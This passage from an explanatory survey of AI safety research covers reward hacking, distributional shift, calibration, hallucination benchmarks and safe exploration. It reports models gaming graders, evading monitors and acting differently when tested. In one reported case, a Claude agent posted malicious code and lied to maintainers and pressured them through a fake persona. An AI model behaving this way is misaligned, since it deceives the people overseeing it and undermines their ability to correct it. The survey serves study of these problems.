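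The experiment gave no bound on mistakes and did not address informed oversight. OpenAI's announcement described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Because the researchers noticed this, they could fix it by adding lines that made depth easier to judge.

### Approval training in 2025 and 2026

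The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and AI companies adopted it to train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

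The trouble has come from reward hacking, in which models find ways to score well without doing the task as intended. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (October 2026) noted that the documentation for recent frontier models shows them doing this, and that their hacks have become more varied and sophisticated. Developers can add an automated monitor and lower the reward when the monitor flags cheating. But a model trained against a monitor can learn hacks too subtle for it to catch, which is the weak discriminator problem from 2016, now in a working system.

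Hu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with a method called GRAFT. When the monitor detects a hack, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters instead of penalizing the model. The researchers delete these parameters after training. In their experiments, the deletion could also remove hacks that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

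Christiano gave a much darker assessment in the annual Hinton Lectures, which he delivered in Toronto in November 2026. He opened the first lecture, *AI alignment: What's working and what's not*, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would pursue goals of their own and people could no longer stop them. According to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, described RLHF as a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for getting a high score, not for helping people. More complex models are learning to game the grading.

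Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in the year. A Claude agent working on an assigned challenge posted malicious code to a public software site. When human maintainers got in its way, it lied to them and used a fake persona to pressure them. The incident is good evidence that a model trained this way may deceive the people who review its work. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since one test cannot separate the effect of human ratings from the effect of the rest of its training.

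A few days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Christiano. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. His act-based designs had depended on users being not far behind their systems in ability, and he now thought AI much better than humans at almost everything might be only a year away.

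Better behavior under a grader is also hard to interpret. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (December 2026) distinguished reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model might see how to cheat on a programming test, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and write honest code. An overseer would rightly approve the code, but that approval would not show what the model would do if it expected no one to check.

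Christiano raised a similar concern in Toronto. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him as saying that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for. Counterfactual oversight was meant to prevent this by choosing which decisions to check only after the system had made them. A test built in advance lacks this protection because the system may distinguish it from ordinary use.

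## Distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Counterfactual oversight protects a learner against changes in its data only while people keep labeling some of its decisions. For the last of their five problems, Amodei and colleagues considered a system that learns from plenty of labeled data and then has to work on different data with few labels or none. Their cleaning robot might use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked on factory floors, or try to wash an office pet with soap. A medical classifier might be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody checks it. Some of the researchers had trained speech recognizers on clean recordings and seen them transcribe noisy speech badly, often with high confidence.

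### Doing well or recognizing failure

Amodei and colleagues wrote $p_0$ for the distribution of the training data and $p^*$ for the distribution the system encounters in use. They wanted a model that often performs well on $p^*$ and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human input. A model can meet the second requirement even when it can't meet the first. For example, nobody can expect a spam filter trained on English mail to sort Portuguese mail correctly, but the filter could still report low confidence in its answers.

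The authors also wanted "statistical assurances" about how often failures would happen. An experiment only measures how often a system failed on the data tested, so an assurance about other data needs a theorem, with an assumption that links $p^*$ to something the builder knows. Much of their discussion is about which assumption to make, even though they had described their focus as empirical. They also came closest here to Taylor and colleagues, who considered the underlying challenge the same as that of inductive ambiguity identification.

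### Reweighting the training data

The most familiar assumption is covariate shift. The mix of inputs may change, but the relation between an input $x$ and its label $y$ stays the same, so that $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$. If Portuguese messages made up 1% of the training mail and make up 20% of the new mail, the builder can count each Portuguese training message 20 times and every other message about 0.8 times. This is importance weighting, and it rests on an identity that holds for any loss $L$:

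$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[L(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,L(x,y)\right].$$

The left side is the average loss on the new data, which the builder wants to know. The right side is an average over the labeled training data. The builder can also use the weights to retrain the model for the new distribution.

The method breaks down when the two distributions are far apart. Suppose the input is a single number that follows a bell curve with variance 1, centered on 0 in training and on 3 in use. The weight of a training example is then $w(x) = e^{3x - 4.5}$. The weights average 1, but their squares average

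$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w(x)^2] = e^{9} \approx 8{,}100.$$

As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of training labels by this figure gives the number of labels from the new distribution that would be equally informative. So 100,000 training labels are about as informative as 12 labels from the new distribution. Half of the new inputs lie above 3, where only about 135 of the training inputs fall. About 16% lie above 4, where there are roughly three training inputs.

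With a difference of 1 between the means, the same 100,000 labels would be worth about 37,000, and with a difference of 2, about 1,800. Small shifts add up across features, so nine independent features that each shift by 1 reduce this number as much as a single feature that shifts by 3. The average can be infinite, for instance if the two bell curves have the same center but the new one has at least twice the variance. The weight is undefined for inputs that never occur in training.

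Amodei and colleagues also objected that nobody can test for covariate shift without new labels. Suppose scammers adopt a phrase that used to appear only in genuine invoices. The incoming mail may look the same as before, even though the correct label for many messages has changed. The weights would all be close to 1, and the estimated error would stay low. They considered such a silent failure a particular problem for safety.

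### Well-specified and partially specified models

Reweighting is unnecessary if the builder's family of models is well specified (also called realizable), because the same model is then best under both distributions. A misspecified family can look nearly as good in training. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line, $y = x - 1/6$, is never off by more than 1/6 on that range, but at $x = 3$ it predicts about 2.8 when the answer is 9. A quadratic fitted to the same data would have predicted 9.

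If the model family is well-specified, the only remaining error comes from having a finite sample. Amodei and colleagues were interested in estimating that error for neural networks with the bootstrap, which means retraining the network on many random resamplings of the data and measuring how much the predictions vary. It was unclear whether this would give usable estimates outside the training distribution. Very expressive families make misspecification less likely, though Amodei and colleagues had noted that even the family of all computer programs may not be enough.

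A builder can instead assume that $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed while $p(y)$ changes. Suppose 80% of flu patients at a clinic have a fever and 10% of its other patients do. If 45% of all patients this week have a fever, the clinic can infer without any new diagnoses that half of all patients have the flu, since $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. This assumption is also easier to test, because a week in which 90% of patients had a fever would contradict it. But it requires a model of patients' symptoms, and Amodei and colleagues pointed to a large empirical literature in which methods of this type did very poorly when the model was wrong.

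They were more hopeful about partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of a distribution and leave the rest open. Their example was a variant of linear regression,

$$y = \langle w^*, x \rangle + v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = 0,$$

where the noise $v$ averages zero at every input and may otherwise behave in any way. It might be lopsided, or larger for some inputs than for others. That is enough to determine the weights $w^*$, and these weights give the lowest squared error even if the distribution of $x$ changes. The builder still has to be right that the relation is linear. Econometricians had developed most of the tools for such models, and Amodei and colleagues did not know whether they would scale to complex problems or only work in simple ones.

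### Estimating errors without labels

Sometimes knowing the error rate is enough. Unsupervised risk estimation tries to calculate a fixed model's average loss on $p^*$ from unlabeled data. This can work even when the new data look nothing like the training data and the model is useless on them, because the correct estimate is then a high loss.

It may seem impossible to measure errors without seeing any right answers. Suppose three spam classifiers examine each message, one looking at the sender, one at the subject line and one at the body. Assume that each is equally accurate on spam and on genuine mail, and that for messages of either kind their errors are independent. Let their accuracies be $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra turns their agreement rate $g_{12}$ into

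$$2g_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1).$$

Suppose that on unlabeled mail the first and second classifiers agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The left sides of the three equations are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2a_1 - 1)^2 = 0.64$, so the first classifier is right 90% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time and the third 70%. Two classifiers would not be enough, because they would give only one equation for two unknowns.

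Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended this idea to losses that depend on a model's probabilities as well as its final answers. Steinhardt was also one of the authors of *Concrete Problems*, which came out the same month. Their main condition is the three-view assumption: the input splits into parts $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ that are independent once the label is known. The loss must also split into one term for each part, apart from a term that doesn't involve the label:

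$$\text{loss}(x,y) = c(x) + \ell_1(x_1,y) + \ell_2(x_2,y) + \ell_3(x_3,y).$$

Under these conditions they proved that an efficient algorithm can estimate the loss to within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1 - \delta$, from a number of unlabeled examples proportional to $\log(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. The constant depends on the number of classes, how rare the rarest class is, how much the loss varies, and how differently the model behaves on different classes. It does not depend on the number of parameters in the model or on the distance between $p_0$ and $p^*$, so the shift that left importance weighting with almost no usable data would not directly change the number of examples needed here.

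The method can't resolve one ambiguity. In the spam example, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would have produced the same agreement rates. Steinhardt and Liang described a model that learns to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 before somebody swaps the names of the two digits. Nobody can detect the swap from unlabeled images, so their algorithm reports the lowest loss over all ways of renaming the classes. This is the true loss as long as the model is right about the classes on average.

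Steinhardt and Liang ran their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To make each image, they picked a digit, chose three pictures of it at random, and took every third pixel from each. They then changed the brightness of the pixels according to their distance from the center, mildly in some tests and severely in others. They trained the model on 10,000 undistorted images. Using another 10,000 images without labels, their method estimated the model's loss accurately across the range of distortions. They also used the method to retrain the model on the unlabeled images. The retrained model did worse than the original when the distortion was small, but performed about as well as one trained on labeled distorted images when the distortion was large.

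The composite images satisfied the three-view assumption because the researchers built them to. In an ordinary photograph of a digit, neighboring pixels come from the same pen stroke. Steinhardt and Liang relaxed the assumption to cover some cases, such as people writing the digit 4 in two ways, but they called it the most restrictive part of their framework. They left open whether the estimate still works if the three parts are only roughly independent.

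### Machine learning with contracts

Amodei and colleagues grouped these approaches under the term "machine learning with contracts", an idea partly from a 2015 talk by Léon Bottou. Ordinary software has contracts. A sorting routine given a list of numbers returns them in order, so a programmer can use it without knowing how it works. A learned component usually has only a brittle contract, which requires new data to resemble its training data.

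A contract is better when it depends on a weaker condition. Steinhardt and Liang say their theorem provides a contract that, if the three-view assumption holds, the true test error is close to the estimate. Reachability analysis gives another kind, in which a system optimizes its performance as long as a known conservative policy can always return it to a safe region. These contracts are less ambitious than the guarantee of zero significant mistakes that Taylor and colleagues wanted. A company can use an accurate estimate of average loss to learn that its filter has stopped working in Lisbon, but not to identify the one forged payment order.

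One approach, which had no theorem behind it, was to train a system on several distributions and hope that whatever worked on all of them would also work on a new one. One author had found this to be true in speech recognition. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers it especially important to test such a system on data very different from anything in its training sets.

Recognizing a distributional shift also doesn't settle how a system should respond. It could ask a person for help, but no one may be available in time, and when the output is complicated, such as a long transcript, it may be unclear what to ask. An agent that can act has other options. A robot that can't make out an instruction could move closer to the speaker, and one that often fails with accents could seek out accented speech to practice on. Amodei and colleagues knew of little work on this approach.

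### The speech experiment and the first detectors

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment to build a speech recognizer that "knows when it is uncertain". Researchers would train a state-of-the-art system on a standard dataset and then test it on noisy and accented speech. Its transcriptions did not have to be good, but its confidence in them had to be well calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the words to which it gave a probability of 70% were right. It also had to stay as accurate as before on the original data. The paper suggested looking for one method that could estimate its own performance on new data in many tasks, including vision and sentiment analysis.

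Within four months, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a very simple method. A classifier normally produces a probability for each class. They used the highest as a measure of confidence and tested whether it was lower for misclassified inputs and for unfamiliar ones. They cited *Concrete Problems* as a reason for wanting to know when a model is wrong.

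The probabilities were misleading if taken at face value. A network trained to recognize handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, so the scores could still separate the two. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well they did so by the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50%.

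| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Chance of ranking a pair correctly | Average confidence on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 61% | 93% |

The method did worst on blog posts, which resemble newspaper text more than tweets do. The score also helped to find ordinary mistakes. On test photographs from the 10 familiar classes, the classifier was wrong about 5% of the time, and its confidence in those wrong answers averaged 80%. A correct answer had a 93% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one.

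Hendrycks and Gimpel included a speech recognizer, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists speech among the areas where the score proved useful. The survey also credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat five years later. But a detector only has to rank inputs, and the speech challenge also required calibration, meaning confidence that matches accuracy. A recognizer that gives clean speech a confidence of 99% and noisy speech 95% ranks them perfectly, but it is badly calibrated if it gets half of the noisy words wrong.

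### Calibration under increasing shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested calibration directly in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of methods under shift. They cited *Concrete Problems* as a reason to care. They tested classifiers on images, text and online advertising data. In the main image tests, they applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is 90% confident about each of 1,000 pictures and gets 700 right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

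Temperature scaling rescales all of a network's scores by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. This simple correction worked well on the original distribution, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew considerably as the distortions became stronger. That is not surprising, since the constant was chosen to fit $p_0$. A developer who checks calibration on held-out data therefore learns little about calibration in deployment.

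Ensembles did best on strongly distorted images. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten copies of a network from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Five copies gave most of the benefit, and a single larger network did not match it. An ensemble loosely resembles a KWIK learner, since its average becomes less confident when its members' predictions differ. But unlike a KWIK learner, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, an ensemble has only the handful that training happened to find, so all ten networks can give the same wrong answer.

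The team also tested digit classifiers on pictures of letters, for which no digit could be correct. Most of the methods still gave highly confident predictions. Even the better results were averages over distortions the researchers had chosen, so they provided no bound on performance under untested distortions.

### Why language models guess

Distributional shift is harder to define for a language model whose training data include a large share of all public text. Much recent work has instead studied the second half of the 2016 requirement, whether a model recognizes that it doesn't know something. A model that fails to recognize this may state a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong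 dates in three attempts.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to reproduce the distribution of a large body of text. They proved a lower bound on errors, the opposite of the learning bounds that Christiano and MIRI were looking for. The proof turns a language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid, by checking whether the model gives it more than a certain probability. If $V$ is the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, then

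$$\text{rate of generated errors} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{rate of misjudged statements} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures a form of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. A model with a small $\delta$ can therefore avoid generating errors only if it can also tell valid statements from invalid ones. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that would let it do so.

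The bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of items seen once in a sample estimates the share not seen at all, a statistical result due to Alan Turing. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, small corrections reduce the bound to about 19%, minus $\delta$.

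The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues list distributional shift as a separate cause of error, so it can only add errors. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in training data and cause some models to answer incorrectly. The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, because a system that answered from a fixed database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never be wrong. Pretraining does not produce such a system because its output would match the distribution of human text very poorly.

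Later training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argued that grading works against this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a model that is 30% sure of an answer expects 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from admitting ignorance. They looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and charging

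$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for each error. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points, so a guess with 30% confidence has an expected score of $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$. Abstaining scores zero and is now the better choice.

Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". The version that appeared in *Nature* the following April, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds experiments with 4,326 short factual questions. Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can reward the wrong behavior:

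| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the instructions made clear that only correct answers counted and errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. So it had known the answers to some of the questions it declined, but only a few.

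In February 2026 the team also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple safeguard, in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have dropped the safeguard. But with a stated penalty of one point per error, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores when they were told that the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

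### Measuring abstention in 2025 and 2026

Models seem to have some usable sense of their own reliability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's decisions to abstain depended mainly on its calibrated confidence and hardly at all on a question's general difficulty. When confidence rose by 10 percentage points, the probability of abstaining fell by about 12 percentage points. It is still unclear whether models abstain at the right level of confidence.

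Few rankings measure this. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) points out that if two models have the same reported accuracy, leaderboards don't show the difference between one that abstains on 5% of questions and one that abstains on 40%. An exception is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of 6,000 difficult questions by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. When it launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the most accurate models tended to guess when they lacked the knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

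Scores have risen a great deal since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version as of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 points and 79% accuracy. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the comparison with 2025 probably understates the improvement.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, when GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at 57%, the lowest rate was 17%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, is still not the most cautious. Its two scores imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% without a full answer, so its hallucination rate must be over 50%. A model can also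 easily get a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. The KWIK game limits "don't know" answers to prevent this strategy.

These questions have known answers, but models also need to abstain when they should on stranger inputs. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to testing shift by corrupting one, two or all three of the sources of information that a model receives about the same event. When all three were unreliable, people declined to answer about 98% of the time, but none of the ten models did so more than 82% of the time. With one reliable source left, people could almost always answer, while models often declined. The models were older ones, the best of which was Gemini 2.5. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses concepts that don't exist, and its results suggest that a model's behavior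 on them is a good guide to its behavior on real but rare concepts, which lie at the edge of its training data.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models abstain. *PhantomBench* cites an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, asking a model to reason step by step improved its abstention in eight cases out of ten. These findings are compatible because the first concerns training and the second concerns prompting. They suggest that better reasoning will not reliably improve abstention unless the training rewards it.

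Some recent work returns to contracts. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a rule for when a trained model should decline to answer. Their method adapts conformal prediction and gives finite-sample guarantees on how often the model answers and how likely its answers are to be correct. In their experiments, 75% of the model's answers were correct. A developer can use such a rule with a network whose hypotheses nobody can list, which was never possible with KWIK learning. But conformal guarantees ordinarily require new questions to be exchangeable with the ones used to set the rule. If users start asking about something else, the developer is back to the condition that Amodei and colleagues called brittle.

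## Safe exploration and learning with catastrophes

A language model can decline to answer a question outside its knowledge, but an agent that learns by acting has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do, and one of them may destroy it. In a post of 28 May 2016, Christiano described a mathematical model in which a learner could avoid every fatal mistake. On 21 June, Amodei and colleagues reviewed existing methods for safe exploration and proposed building a varied set of test environments.

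### Why exploration is dangerous

Reinforcement learning agents explore by taking actions that don't currently look best but may teach them something. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, is to act at random a small share of the time. In a video game, the worst result is some lost points. But suppose a helicopter's controller makes ten choices a second, 1% of them at random, and one random choice in 1,000 causes a crash. In ten hours it would make 3,600 random choices, so its chance of flying that long without crashing is below 3%.

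A method called R-max treats every action the agent doesn't know well as if it would earn the highest possible reward. A cleaning robot using R-max might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet because it had never done so. Amodei and colleagues warned that more sophisticated methods could be worse, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more harm than one that acts at random.

Punishing the agent for accidents doesn't solve the problem, because the agent learns about the punishment only by having an accident. It needs some knowledge of danger in advance. Amodei and colleagues thought a little was often enough. In their example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to see which is safer.

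In practice, engineers often write that knowledge into the system by hand. They might program a robot helicopter to gain altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground, overriding its learned controller. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

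### Six approaches from 2016

Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. They sorted the existing work into six approaches:

- Risk-sensitive criteria: the agent optimizes its worst-case result, or keeps the chance of a very bad result small, instead of maximizing its average reward. Nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks.
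- Demonstrations: examples from an expert give the agent a good starting policy (a rule for choosing actions), so that it has less need to explore.
- Simulated exploration: the agent makes its worst mistakes in a simulator, although no simulator captures everything.
- Bounded exploration: the agent experiments freely wherever even its worst action would do limited harm, as a quadcopter can when it is high above the ground.
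- Trusted policy oversight: the agent may do anything from which a trusted policy could recover, such as diving when there is still time to pull out.
- Human oversight: the agent checks risky actions with a person. It may have too many questions, or need answers too quickly. It also has to know which actions are risky and find something safe to do while it waits.

Some work on bounded exploration already included theorems, and two papers that Amodei and colleagues cited show what those theorems required.

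### Being able to return home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that most guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually recover from any mistake. This assumption is false for a helicopter, which cannot repair itself after a crash, but researchers usually presented it as a harmless technical assumption.

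In Moldovan and Abbeel's alternative, the user chooses a safety level, such as 99%. Someone may recall the agent at an unpredictable time. An exploration plan is safe if, wherever the agent is then, it can follow a return policy that brings it home with an overall probability of at least the chosen level. This probability accounts for both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about the world.

To explore safely, a rover has to be likely enough to choose a route home. Suppose a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other over a cliff, and the rover can't tell them apart. A way back certainly exists, but the rover has only an even chance of choosing it, so at a safety level of 99% it has to stay out of the valley.

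Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any safe plan exists is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases is very unlikely. They replaced their safety condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the agent's average estimate of how the world behaves and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain. Every plan that passes is safe by the original definition, but the agent may reject some safe plans. In experiments that included a simulation of Martian terrain, with grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, their method explored better than standard methods.

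A safety level of 99% still allows the agent to be lost one time in 100. The figure also depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If the rover starts out assigning no probability to soft ground, it can get stuck on a route it considered perfectly safe.

### Enlarging a safe region step by step

The other paper has a guarantee much closer to "not even once". Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, studied how a robot can tune its own controller without testing a dangerous setting. They extended a 2015 algorithm called SafeOpt. The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a limit $L$ on how quickly safety can change from one setting to another. If $g(a)$ is the safety margin at setting $a$, then for any other setting $a'$,

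$$g(a') \ge g(a) - L\,|a' - a|.$$

Suppose the margin $g$ is a drone's distance from an obstacle minus the required minimum, in centimeters, and changing a setting by one step changes $g$ by at most 2 cm. At setting 10 the margin is 6 cm, so settings 7 to 13 must also be safe. The drone tries 13, finds a margin of 4 cm, and can now go up to 15. There the margin is 1 cm. Setting 16 might be 1 cm too close, so the drone never tries it.

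Real measurements are noisy, so the algorithm uses the lower end of a confidence interval in place of the measured margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses, the robot completes the whole series of tests without trying an unsafe setting. They also proved that after a limited number of tests it finds a setting close to the best one it can reach safely. It won't find a better setting that lies beyond a dangerous stretch. In experiments, the algorithm tuned the control laws of a real quadrotor.

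The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the safety function, as long as the function is smooth enough. This gives it the same kind of strength as results in online learning, but smoothness is a demanding assumption outside engineering. A forged payment order can look almost exactly like a genuine one, so a payment system could learn very little about the next order from a thousand harmless ones. Bayesian optimization also works best with only a few settings, whereas a neural network may have billions of parameters.

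In June 2016, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* combined this method with a requirement that the agent be able to return. In its simulation, a rover exploring a 120 by 70 meter area of Martian terrain covered over 80% of the ground it could safely reach, without entering a crater or climbing a hill. A rover that avoided dangerous ground but did not plan for its return soon had no safe path to its next target.

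### Christiano's catastrophe oracle

Christiano's model does not assume smoothness. His example of a catastrophe was a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He wrote that traditional machine learning typically has no reliable way to avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions, which his model replaces with a source of advice.

The agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, the agent has access to an oracle that can tell whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle might be an employee who reads transcripts and flags the alarming ones. The oracle should flag a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the agent's observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to cope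 with them.

The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has done anything in the real world. Once the agent is acting, it has no time to consult the oracle. The learner fails if any real episode produces a catastrophic transcript.

Christiano measured performance by two numbers, the probability of failure and the total reward if the learner does not fail. A regret bound would add these together, so a good average could hide a disaster. He also changed the standard of comparison to the best policy, within some class, that never makes a catastrophic decision, so the learner doesn't have to match a reckless policy that happened to be lucky.

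A person can act as the oracle only for fairly weak systems. A powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless, so Christiano wanted people and AI systems to judge its actions together, as a team more competent than the system. The team would also need a solution to the informed oversight problem.

### The hardening loop

With unlimited access to the oracle, avoiding catastrophes is simple. Christiano showed how to "harden" any online learning algorithm by adding a loop before each real episode:

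1. Run the learner in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If one of them is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If none of them is, start the real episode.

The loop ends because a competent learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose a car has 100 candidate driving policies, one of which never makes a catastrophic decision, and each transcript contains one decision, whether to brake. If the car follows the majority of the policies that have not yet failed, the halving bound from the spam filter example applies, and the loop can find at most six imaginary accidents.

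The filter's last mistake could come arbitrarily late. Here all six mistakes happen before the car moves, because the loop searches for the decisive cases instead of waiting for them. Christiano argued that, in general, the number of catastrophes the loop finds is at most the number of episodes plus the time the learner needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy.

The weakness is the search in step 1. If an agent makes 20 observations in an episode and each can take only ten values (a single camera image can take vastly more), there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences. A computer testing a billion per second would need about 3,200 years, and it would have to repeat the search each time it found a catastrophe.

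Christiano proposed adversarial training as a substitute. A second learner plays the part of the environment and earns a reward for causing catastrophes. If the second learner fails several times in a row, the real episode begins, in the hope that the real environment won't cause a catastrophe either. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and didn't think it could work on its own.

### Shah's objection to a policy that is always safe

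The argument for convergence assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, called this a fairly strong assumption. If the oracle judges only by outcomes, and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, then for every outcome the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. For example, if a child runs out from behind a parked van one meter in front of the car, no driving policy can prevent the collision. The hardening loop would find this case, punish the learner for it, and repeat the search forever.

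Shah saw two ways out. One is to limit what the environment can do, but then somebody has to know the limits. The other is for the oracle to judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome, by checking whether the agent knowingly acted in a way that would cause something bad. Christiano's requirement of a catastrophically bad decision suggests the second approach. But Shah thought this would change the goal from preventing every catastrophe to something closer to making the agent robustly corrigible, meaning that it reliably accepts and supports human correction.

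He also doubted that avoiding catastrophes needed separate treatment. He suggested that even a corrigible agent of modest ability would know enough to avoid them in practice, though he supported research into stronger guarantees. The disagreement is about how often a well-meaning agent would make a fatal mistake, which the model doesn't address.

### Bandits with enormous losses

Christiano's loop has to search everywhere because it starts with no information about where the danger is. Taylor developed two models in which the learner starts with rough information about this, and Ryan Carey wrote them up. Both are bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of $K$ options, called arms, and observes only how the chosen arm performed. An arm could be a complete driving policy.

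If $R$ is an arm's reward and $C$ its chance of causing a catastrophe, its net payoff is

$$M = R - \frac{C}{\tau}.$$

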